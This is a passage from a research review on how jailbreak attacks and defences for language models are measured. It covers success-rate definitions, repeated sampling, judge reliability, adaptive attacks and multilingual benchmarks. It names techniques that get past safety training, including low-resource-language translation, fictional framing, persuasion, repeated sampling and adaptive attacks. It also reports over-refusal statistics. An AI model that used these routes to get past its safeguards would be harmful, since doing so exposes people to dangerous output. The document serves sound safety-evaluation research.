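Papers use at least three definitions of the defence success rate (DSR), which can give different results for the same defence. For example, the results differ if a defence reduces the number of successful attacks from 60 to 15 out of 100, and 55 of the 85 failed attacks end in a refusal and 30 in an off-topic response.

| Definition of DSR | Calculation | Result |
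|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks blocked | 85/100 | 85% |
| Share of responses containing a refusal phrase | 55/100 | 55% |
| Relative reduction in ASR | (60 − 15)/60 | 75% |

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) measures a defence by the share of attacks that produce a safe output. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same, with GPT-4o judging whether each response blocked the harmful aim. This measure also counts as successes the attacks that would have failed without the defence, which are 40 of the 85 in the example.

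*SoK*, a review of attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses the relative reduction in attack success rate (ASR), which gives a defence no credit for attacks the model already blocked. Llama 3.1 8B blocked 38.1% of attacks without TERM, the defence that Dang and colleagues propose, and 97.0% with it, a relative reduction of 95%. Llama 3.2 3B blocked 95.0% without TERM and 95.6% with it, a relative reduction of 11%. The weakness of this measure is that a fall in ASR from 2% to 1% counts as much as a fall from 60% to 30%.

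Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, count a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it misses failures in which the model goes off topic. It can also count a response as a refusal when the model apologises and then complies. One entry on the list is just "As an", so a response containing "As an example" would count as a refusal.

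A paper therefore needs to state which definition it uses and give the counts of successes without the defence, successes with it, refusals and other failures, so that readers can calculate all three figures. Readers also need the results for each attack. Gao and colleagues highlight an average DSR above 98%, but in a larger test on the Vicuna model the average was 86.5%, because the defence stopped only 20.8% of the attempts made with one method.

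### How the number of attempts changes the result

An attacker who fails can try again. If every attempt on a request has the same independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. A paper that allows 90 attempts can therefore report a far higher ASR than one that allows a single attempt, even if its attack is no better.

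Real requests differ in difficulty, so putting the average $p$ into the formula can mislead. Suppose $p$ is 0.02 for half the requests and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.01, but the expected ASR after 90 attempts is 42%, not the 60% the formula gives using the average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats each request's probability as unknown and models how it varies.

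Most papers that allow several attempts count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter rule that requires every attempt to succeed. With $p = 0.5$ and five attempts, the ASR is 97% under the usual rule and 3% under the stricter one. The usual rule is suited to assessing the risk from a persistent attacker who needs only one harmful answer, while the stricter rule measures how dependable an attack is.

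*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) showed that these choices can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request, and the fictional attack was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional attack rose to 66%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

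Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer, even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in plain words. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, an LLM judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Researchers who give an attack 100 attempts should also compare it with the plain request sent 100 times, so that they don't credit the attack with successes that repetition alone can produce.

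### Keyword lists, classifiers and LLM judges

All these figures depend on who or what judges whether a response is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways.

Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of the listed refusal phrases. A classifier, here a model trained on human preferences between responses, gives each response a risk score and counts scores above 0.5. The LLM judge, Qwen3 30B, follows written instructions from an earlier benchmark called StrongREJECT. It decides whether the response is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), and rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is from 1 to 5. The score is

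$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

and an attack succeeds if $z$ is above 0.5. A response that does not refuse and gets ratings of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, so it counts. With ratings of 3 and 3 it scores exactly 0.5 and does not.

The table gives the ASR across the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
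| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource-language attack puts the request into a language with little training text and translates the response back into English. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the LLM judge. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 of them only translated the request. When the request was for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, for example, the output was a clumsy English restatement of the request. Vicuna had probably treated the request as a translation task. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no apology, even though it gives the user nothing. The LLM judge was instructed to count a response with no relevant content as a refusal.

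Keyword matching would also wrongly count the 30 off-topic responses in the example of 100 attacks as successes, giving an ASR of 45% with the defence instead of 15%.

The LLM judge's figures are more believable here than the classifier's, but nobody has checked them against human labels for these responses. The judge, Qwen3 30B, also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which received its highest average score. The classifier's figure for that attack was only 6.7%. The gap may come partly from the judge favouring its own prompts and partly from the classifier missing harmful answers.

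Two measures describe a judge's errors. Precision is the share of the responses it marks harmful that really are harmful, and recall is the share of the harmful responses that it finds. They determine the reported figure:

$$\text{Reported ASR} = \text{True ASR} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three LLM judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If the true attack success rate were 40%, the classifier would report 47%. An LLM judge with a precision of 0.9 would report 29% if its recall were 0.65 and 3% if its recall were 0.06.

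Other comparisons of automated judges with people found the same kinds of errors. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a GPT judge rarely marked harmless responses as harmful but agreed poorly with people overall, while the classifier Llama Guard flagged many harmless responses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator marked 494 of 618 sampled responses as harmful, and the automated grader marked 402. Most of the sampled responses were ones that had been difficult for the grader, so the grader's error rate on ordinary responses is probably lower.

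Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found no clear relationship between LLM judges' agreement and their accuracy across 100 kinds of harmful behaviour. An attack success rate (ASR) that matches the human one is also weak evidence that a judge is reliable. Xu and colleagues measure reliability by the gap between the two rates, but a judge that misses ten harmful responses and wrongly flags ten harmless ones would have a gap of zero.

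A judge's false positives matter more when each request is attempted many times. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, then after 50 attempts it would flag at least one response for 39.5% of requests, even if no attack worked. This probably affected the test with 100 plain repetitions. Keyword matching gave an ASR of 100%, the classifier 80% and the LLM judge 50%, and some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Nguyen and colleagues read the responses informally and estimated the ASR at about 42%. A judge that is accurate enough for single responses may therefore be unsuitable for choosing the worst of 100.

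### What a paper has to report

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on rates that cannot be compared. For example, one rate may be the share of requests for which an attack succeeds at least once in 50 attempts, and another the share of single responses judged harmful.

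To allow comparison, a paper must state what counts as success and whether the percentage refers to responses or requests. It must also report the number of attempts, the stopping rule, the model's version, system instructions and temperature, and the result for unmodified requests with the same number of attempts. It must give the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and the judge's precision and recall on a human-labelled sample. Nguyen and colleagues add that the sample should cover every attack and language in the study, since a judge's error rate may vary between them.

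An attack success rate (ASR) of 15% measured over 100 attacks has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 23%. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 papers on model safety in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* and found that only 10% used statistical methods to analyse the ASR in more depth. In their own tests of seven small models, adding or removing a safety instruction or a short template could change the results significantly. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their full experiment, so their smaller differences may be noise, although the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% is too large to be explained that way.

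### What a defence costs

A model that refuses every request has a perfect DSR but is useless. Xu and colleagues point out that a defence can also score well by producing safe-looking but uninformative text. Researchers therefore also measure the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the defended model fails to answer. They test this with requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

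Researchers also compare the defended and undefended models' answers to ordinary instructions. If the defence has done no damage, the defended model should win about 50% of these comparisons. Dang and colleagues measured both side effects on Llama 3.1 8B, using seven attack methods.

| Defence | DSR | Over-refusal | Win rate against the undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 5.6% | 50% |
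| ROSE | 79.9% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% | 2.1% | 50.0% |
| TERM | 97.0% | 1.4% | 50.5% |

ROSE steers the model's choice of words away from what it would write if told to be unsafe. Compared with no defence, it doubled the DSR and refused four more harmless requests in every hundred. The win rate shows that its answers to ordinary instructions were almost always worse. Neither DSR nor over-refusal measures this loss of quality, since a low over-refusal rate means only that the model tried to answer.

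TERM adjusts the model's internal computation when its attention becomes more diffuse than it was while reading the prompt. Dang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Two reduced versions kept a DSR of about 94% but refused 78% and 83% of the harmless requests. Judged by DSR alone, they would have looked nearly as good as the full method.

Dang and colleagues combine the two rates by subtracting over-refusal from DSR, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight. That may not suit a real service. On Gemma 3 4B, TERM raised DSR by 20.6 points and over-refusal by 3.1. If a service received 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless but sensitive requests, and the same rates applied, TERM would stop about 21 more attacks and refuse about 310 more harmless requests. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful attack does.

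The averages also hide changes in both directions. On Qwen3 14B, TERM blocked 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously succeeded but let through 8.6% that had previously failed. Defences can also make models less accurate and slower. TERM lowered Llama 3.1's score on school mathematics problems from 86.9% to 84.2%. Among the defences that Xu and colleagues timed, one that rewrites the model's output added about 30 seconds, and one that works through prior training added 0.2 seconds.

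### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack uses prompts that the researchers prepared without reference to the defence. An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence, as a determined attacker would. Kim and colleagues explain why the difference matters. A defence should withstand every attack, so its strength is its DSR against the worst one, and for any particular attack $A_0$

$$\min_A \text{DSR}(A) \le \text{DSR}(A_0)$$

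A result from a fixed set of prompts is therefore an upper bound on a defence's strength. If a defence blocks 95% of the prompts, its true strength may be anywhere from 95% to close to zero.

Kim and colleagues demonstrated this with a harmless task that leaves no doubt about whether the judge is right. They defined an output as unsafe if it contained the word "purple", and trained three small models never to write it. Further training on examples of an automated attack made the models resistant to new examples of that attack. The researchers then reran the attack, this time targeting the newly trained models. The table gives the DSR.

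| Model | Ordinary questions | Attacks prepared earlier | Attacks adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 8.7% |
| Vicuna | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 100% | 100% | 7.7% |

The attackers knew the models' internal parameters, which users of a commercial chatbot do not. The training did not prevent the adapted attacks, but it made them take much more computation. A filter that rejects any output containing "purple" does solve the task. Real harms have no equally simple test, and a filter is only as good as its definition of harm.

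Fixed tests can also rank defences wrongly. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compared a reminder of the model's safety duties with spotlighting, which tells the model to treat part of its prompt as data, not instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR under fixed prompts was 8.0% with the reminder and 7.0% with spotlighting, a difference well within chance. Under an adaptive attacker, the ASR was 16.3% with the reminder and 31.3% with spotlighting. A developer who relied on the fixed test could easily have chosen spotlighting, which the adaptive attacker defeated about twice as often. The paper's own layered defence had the lowest ASR on both models tested, but its ASR on a Qwen model still rose from 9.7% to 45.0% once the attacker adapted.

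Other tests found larger drops. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that kept the success rate of a fixed attack near zero failed against an adaptive attack in about one case in three. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that the ASR against one defence for AI agents rose from 2% on a standard benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack. It also reports an ASR of 100% against Circuit Breakers, a training-based defence. In Xu and colleagues' tests on a Llama model, Circuit Breakers had reduced the ASR of 13 existing attacks by an average of 77%.

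More recent commercial models do better, but adaptive attacks still succeed more often than fixed ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates almost never worked against either model, while the strongest adaptive method succeeded in roughly 5% to 9% of attempts. An attacker who kept trying would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once. An adaptive test still gives only an upper bound on a defence's strength, because someone may later find a better attack, but that bound is usually much tighter than one from fixed prompts. TERM's DSR of 97% comes from giving every defence the same prepared prompts, and Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

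## Testing defences across languages and countries

Researchers ran nearly all the attacks described so far in English. Choi and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues, in which more than 90% of nearly 300 publications on model safety covered only English. A model that refuses to help with fraud in English may still help a user who writes in Hausa, or one who asks about a scam that exists only in South Korea. To test this, researchers need harmful requests for other languages and countries, and how they produce these requests determines what the results can show. The defence tested is usually the model's own safety training, with no added filter.

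### Translated, adapted and locally written items

The cheapest method is to translate English requests. If the translation is good, any change in the attack success rate (ASR) should come from the language. But a translated test contains only the harms its English authors thought of, so it will not include fraud based on *jeonse*, the lump-sum deposit that many Korean tenants pay. Translation can also change the request. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, by Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), reports on a test in ten languages by government AI safety institutes and concludes that literal translation is not enough. For example, English names left in a translated prompt make it a mixture of two languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, adds that requests combining several harms often change meaning in translation.

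Researchers can instead adapt a request, keeping its harmful aim but replacing American institutions, places and people with local ones. As with survey questions, testing every combination of language and setting separates the two effects. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, did this for 670 tasks on subjects such as terrorism and organised crime. Each task had four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or a Korean setting. Written for attack success rates, their calculation of the effect of the setting is

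$$\text{Setting effect} = \frac{(\text{ASR}_{\text{En,KR}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{En,US}}) + (\text{ASR}_{\text{Ko,KR}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{Ko,US}})}{2}$$

Keeping the setting fixed and changing the language shows the effect of the language. Models generally produced less harmful content in Korean, though in some models a Korean setting partly cancelled that reduction. The researchers had expected Korean settings to get past safety training designed around Western examples. When they made the requests directly, without jailbreak disguises, using Korean reduced harmful content only slightly in closed models and increased it in open ones. Some of the apparent safety in Korean therefore came from the disguises working less well in that language.

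The remaining method is to have local people write requests about harms they know. This can reveal dangers that translation and adaptation would miss, but it changes the language, the country and the request together, so a high ASR could come from any of them. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) notes that recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and costly, and that language models often refuse to write harmful test items in their place.

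### XL-SafetyBench

XL-SafetyBench, which Choi and colleagues published in May 2026 and have since revised, has 5,500 items for ten country-language pairs, including India with Hindi and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) with Arabic. Of these, 4,500 are jailbreak prompts. They cover 50 types of harm per country, half shared by all ten countries and half specific to that country. Language models with web search proposed the local types and wrote the requests, and two native speakers per country chose the best. An automated attacker then disguised each request until it got past GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, producing three prompts per request.

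GPT-5.2 judges the responses. The ASR is the share that help with the harmful aim, including those that give only partial or indirect guidance. The neutral-safe rate (NSR) is the share that are irrelevant or incoherent. The rest are refusals that recognise what the user wants, so

$$\text{ASR} + \text{NSR} + \text{refusal rate} = 100\%$$

The other 1,000 items test cultural awareness. In each, a user asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions a local taboo or legal problem as a minor detail, such as giving chrysanthemums as a thank-you present in France, where they signify death. The cultural sensitivity rate (CSR) measures how often the model notices:

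$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{relevant responses that recognise the problem}}{\text{all relevant responses}}$$

Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models and 27 local ones, each built for the language of one of the countries. The table gives results for eight of the leading models, with averages for all ten in the last row.

| Model | ASR, ten countries | ASR, United States | ASR, UAE | CSR, ten countries |
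|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 21.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 18.1% | 7.1% | 40.4% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 30.4% | 78.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 40.4% | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 94.0% | 68.7% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 97.8% | 13.8% |
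| All ten models | 44.8% | 34.5% | 57.0% | 49.9% |

These models were current in the spring of 2026 and newer ones have followed, so the scores are a record of that period.

The average ASR was lowest in the United States and highest in the UAE. The gap is large, but each country has its own prompts in its own language, so it could come from weaker safety training in Arabic, the kinds of harm in the Emirati set, or disguises that happened to be better. General skill in the language does not seem to explain the gap, since scores on a multilingual knowledge test had almost no correlation with ASR (−0.03) after Choi and colleagues removed the average differences between models and between languages. Local types of harm had an average ASR only 1.1 percentage points higher than shared types, though the requests about shared types also mentioned local banks, apps and laws.

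The way the prompts were chosen also affects the comparison between models. Every prompt had already worked against a model from OpenAI or Google, and those companies' newer models may share some of the same weaknesses. Anthropic's models, Llama and Mistral didn't have this disadvantage, but Llama and Mistral still had the highest rates, so prompt selection can't explain all the differences between models.

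### Safety and cultural awareness

Across the ten leading models, those with a higher ASR tended to have a lower CSR (r = −0.74). This is weak evidence that one kind of training improves both, because the correlation weakened to −0.27 when Choi and colleagues kept only the seven closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which did badly on both tests, account for nearly all of the difference. Leaving out only those two and keeping Qwen, the third open model, also gives −0.27.

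The correlation between noticing cultural problems and resisting jailbreaks was −0.27, but seven models are too few to rule out a link, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.85 to 0.61. Removing Grok alone would change the correlation to −0.57. The results for individual models are better evidence that a model can do well at one without doing well at the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest CSR but helped with 43% of the jailbreak prompts, while Grok resisted more of those prompts than Gemini did but noticed only a quarter of the cultural problems.

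Models often missed taboos that they could identify when asked directly. On average, the ten models recognised a problem 83.2% of the time when a user asked about it in a short, direct question, but only 49.9% of the time when the same problem was a detail in a larger task. Grok fell from 83.9% to 25.4% and GPT-5.4 from 84.9% to 64.4%, so a test with only direct questions would have rated them almost equally. The larger tasks were also longer and framed differently, which may explain some of the drop.

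Changing the language of the prompt made little difference to the average CSR. Across the seven countries where Choi and colleagues compared English with the local language, the average was 47.5% in both. Models did slightly better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly better in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. These changes were between 0.9 and 6.3 points, too small to explain the gap in CSR between the United States (69.5%) and India (37.7%).

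### Models that look safe because they did not understand

CroissantLLM, a small French model, had an ASR of 8.0%, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to help with most of the harmful requests because it could not produce a usable answer; 62.9% of its responses were irrelevant or incoherent. On the French version of the multilingual knowledge test, which has four options per question, it scored 21.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

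Across the 27 local models, ASR and NSR had a correlation of −0.81. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this partly follows from the arithmetic. If every model refused 40% of prompts, each model's ASR and NSR would add up to 60% and the correlation would be −1, whatever the reason for the irrelevant responses. The separate rates are more informative. Seven local models had an ASR below 35%, and four of those gave more irrelevant responses than refusals.

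The last column of the next table divides the ASR by the share of responses that were not irrelevant or incoherent.

| Model | ASR | NSR | Refused | ASR among responses that engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM (France) | 8.0% | 62.9% | 29.1% | 22% |
| Param2 17B (India) | 24.2% | 72.7% | 3.1% | 89% |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | 34.7% | 1.6% | 63.7% | 35% |
| EXAONE 236B (South Korea) | 45.6% | 3.6% | 50.8% | 47% |

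Param2 almost never refused, and it nearly always helped when it understood a request, so its lower ASR does not show that it is safer than Sarvam. The adjusted figure does not predict how Param2 would behave if it understood every prompt, because the prompts it did understand may have been simpler. But if a developer improved its Hindi without improving its safety training, its ASR would probably rise.

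A model that knows a language well can still be unsafe in it. The Korean model A.X-K1 scored 82.4% on the Korean knowledge test, almost the same as GPT-5.4, but its ASR on the Korean prompts was 90.0%, compared with 45.3% for GPT-5.4. Models built for a particular country also lacked cultural awareness. EXAONE had the highest CSR among them, at 30%.

### National models and the cost of fine-tuning

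Governments often support national or "sovereign" models, hoping they will understand local people better than American models do. In October 2025, Chae, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, using ten models and the languages of six countries. They also put ten harmful requests into each of 75 existing jailbreak templates. The attacks succeeded 15.6% of the time against Meta's Llama 3 8B, and between 32.2% and 73.6% of the time against models from smaller companies that mainly serve their home markets.

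Typhoon, a Thai model, and Nordic-Llama, a Swedish one, offer the most useful comparison because their developers built both from Llama 3 8B. Their attack success rates were about two to three times as high as the original's. The further training seems to have weakened Llama's safety training, and it produced no measurable gain in local knowledge. On multiple-choice questions about Thailand, Typhoon scored 45.8% and the original Llama 47.1%. On questions about Norway, Nordic-Llama scored 61.4% and Llama 62.4%.

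National models did not always do worse on local knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B scored highest on the Chinese questions, ahead of GPT-4o. The safety results come from one attack method and ten different requests, so the 750 responses per model are much less informative than responses to 750 different requests would be. The models Chae and colleagues tested are also now old, but the risk they describe still applies to any developer who adapts an open model to a new language without repeating the safety tests.

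### TukaBench and African languages

Much better models can also fail to understand requests in languages with little training text. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, June 2026, since revised with newer models) measured this in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. The researchers translated 100 harmful requests from an existing English benchmark, adapted the same 100 to African settings, and added 343 that people in Nigeria had written about local harms. Translators then adapted the Nigerian requests to each language's region. The test labels each response as jailbroken, refused or deflected. A deflected response neither helps nor refuses, usually because the model misunderstood the request.

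The table gives results for all three sets of requests together, with the African figures averaged over six languages.

| Model | Jailbroken, English | Jailbroken, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
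| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, refusals fell by 15 points, but harmful answers rose by only one or two points. Most of the lost refusals became deflections. Someone who saw only the ASR would conclude that the models were about as safe in Yoruba as in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites 2024 research that found a larger danger, with models about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's result shows that a smaller recent model can still have that problem.

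TukaBench's adapted requests also exist in English, so its data allow the same comparison of language and setting as ROK-FORTRESS. The next table gives the ASR for each combination, with the African-language figures averaged over all seven languages.

| Model | English, original | African, original | English, adapted | African, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 11% | 8% |
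| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 17% | 38% |

For GPT-5.2, the African setting raised the ASR by about seven points and the language raised it by three. For Haiku, the setting raised it by ten points and the language by 25. A benchmark that was only translated would therefore have missed most of the increase for GPT-5.2 but caught most of it for Haiku. The effect of the setting is less certain than the effect of the language, because adapting the prompts changed more than the names. In one example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about how Ugandan schools cheat, which a journalist might also ask.

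Akinode and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on harmless requests. In English, it refused 99% of the original harmful requests and 72% of the matching harmless ones. In six African languages, it refused about 93% and 59%. Refusals fell for both kinds of request, and the gap between them did not narrow.

### Whether the judge understands the language

The TukaBench figures depend on GPT-4.1's judgements of the responses. To check these judgements, three native speakers of each of six languages labelled 250 responses from five models. GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority label 79.8% of the time in Swahili, 69.5% in Hausa, 66.1% in Chichewa, 60.6% in Yoruba, 57.8% in Igbo and 57.0% in Amharic. Average agreement was only slightly higher with newer judges, rising from 65.1% with GPT-4.1 to 68.2% with Claude Opus 5 and 69.5% with Gemini 3.5.

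These errors could change the main result. The native speakers found that GPT-5.2 refused 52.3% of the requests in their sample and gave a harmful answer to 25.7%. By GPT-4.1's labels, GPT-5.2's figures for the full test were 83.1% and 9.3%. The sample of 50 prompts may have been unusually hard, but even on the locally written requests, GPT-5.2's ASR in those languages was only about 13% by GPT-4.1's labels. GPT-5.2's refusals may have fallen by much more than the measured drop from 90.7% to 83.1%. The native speakers did not label any English responses, so nobody can calculate a corrected figure.

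Other studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports strong agreement between an LLM judge and native speakers on whether responses were safe (kappa of 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali, and 0.81 in Marathi). *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which agreement was very low in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and others in which nobody had checked the judge. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Choosing between safe and unsafe is easier than also recognising a deflection, so a judge that does well on one task in Bengali may do badly on another. Choi and colleagues checked their judge in seven of their ten countries, so its accuracy in French, Indonesian and Turkish is unknown.

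The government institutes' joint test suggests why judges make mistakes. Models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct refusal, which might seem impolite in those cultures. In several other languages, including Swahili and Telugu, they sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A judge that looks for blunt refusals could misclassify both kinds of response. Vij and colleagues concluded that people still need to check the results, especially for subtle or mixed responses.

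### When people replace the judge

Using native speakers instead of an LLM judge creates a different difficulty, because each language has its own raters. For *Same Model, Different Weakness* (May 2026), Ford, Van Doren and colleagues had translators put 363 English attack scenarios into Mexican Spanish. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image. Nine Americans rated the English responses, and nine Mexicans rated the Spanish ones. An attack counted as successful if a rater considered the response at all harmful.

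| Model | ASR in English | ASR in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| All four | 27.8% | 22.6% |

General leniency among the Mexican raters could explain the lower average ASR in Spanish, but not the rise in Qwen Omni's ASR. Qwen Omni replaced Pixtral as the most vulnerable model, so applying the same correction to every model's English score would not produce the Spanish ranking.

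Role-play and other verbal tricks worked less well in Spanish than in English, while harmful images worked better. Ford and colleagues attribute this to safety training that is tuned to English rhetoric. But training that recognised these tricks only in English should make them less successful in English than in Spanish. A simpler explanation is that translation weakened the verbal tricks, which were written in English, although this doesn't explain why images worked better in Spanish. Ford and colleagues accept that testing prompts originally written in Spanish would help to settle the question.

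### A procedure for reporting results by country

A test that compares countries should contain two sets of requests, a common set translated into every language and a local set written with native speakers. Translating the local set into English as well lets researchers compare both sets in both languages and so separate the effect of language from that of setting. Each harmful request should have a harmless counterpart on the same subject. If researchers keep only attacks that succeeded against certain models, they should name those models and preferably choose them from several developers.

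The researchers should label each response as harmful, refused or off-topic and report the share in each category. The table gives results for an invented model in one country.

| | Common set, English | Common set, local language | Local set, English | Local set, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8% | 10% | 14% | 15% |
| Refused | 90% | 70% | 82% | 60% |
| Off-topic | 2% | 20% | 4% | 25% |
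| Harmless requests answered | 92% | 75% | 90% | 68% |

The local requests raise the harmful share by about six percentage points. The local language raises it by one or two points but has a much larger effect on comprehension. Among responses that engaged with the request, the harmful share rises from 8% in the first column to 20% in the last. People in this country also get less help with harmless requests, which the attack success rate does not measure.

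The human-labelled sample for checking the judge should include, for every language, some responses the judge marked as safe, to reveal harmful ones it missed. For example, a judge might report an ASR of 20% in both Swahili and Amharic, with a precision of 0.9 in each. If it finds 90% of the harmful responses in Swahili but only 45% in Amharic, the true rates are 20% and 40%. If people rate the responses instead, some bilingual raters should judge responses in both languages to check whether one panel is stricter.

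The interval around each rate should reflect the number of different requests, not the number of disguised versions. A single score for consistency across languages also needs careful interpretation. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found only 12.8% agreement between languages when ten models were given translated versions of the same prompts. If such a score requires every language to agree, it falls as researchers add languages. For example, if a model gave its usual verdict 80% of the time in each of ten languages, and the results were independent, it would give that verdict in all ten only about 11% of the time.

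The report should give each model's results by country, with the test date, and put cultural awareness in a separate column. An average can hide large differences between countries. In XL-SafetyBench, Grok 4.20's average attack success rate was 31%, but the rate was 3% in the United States and 48% in Spain.
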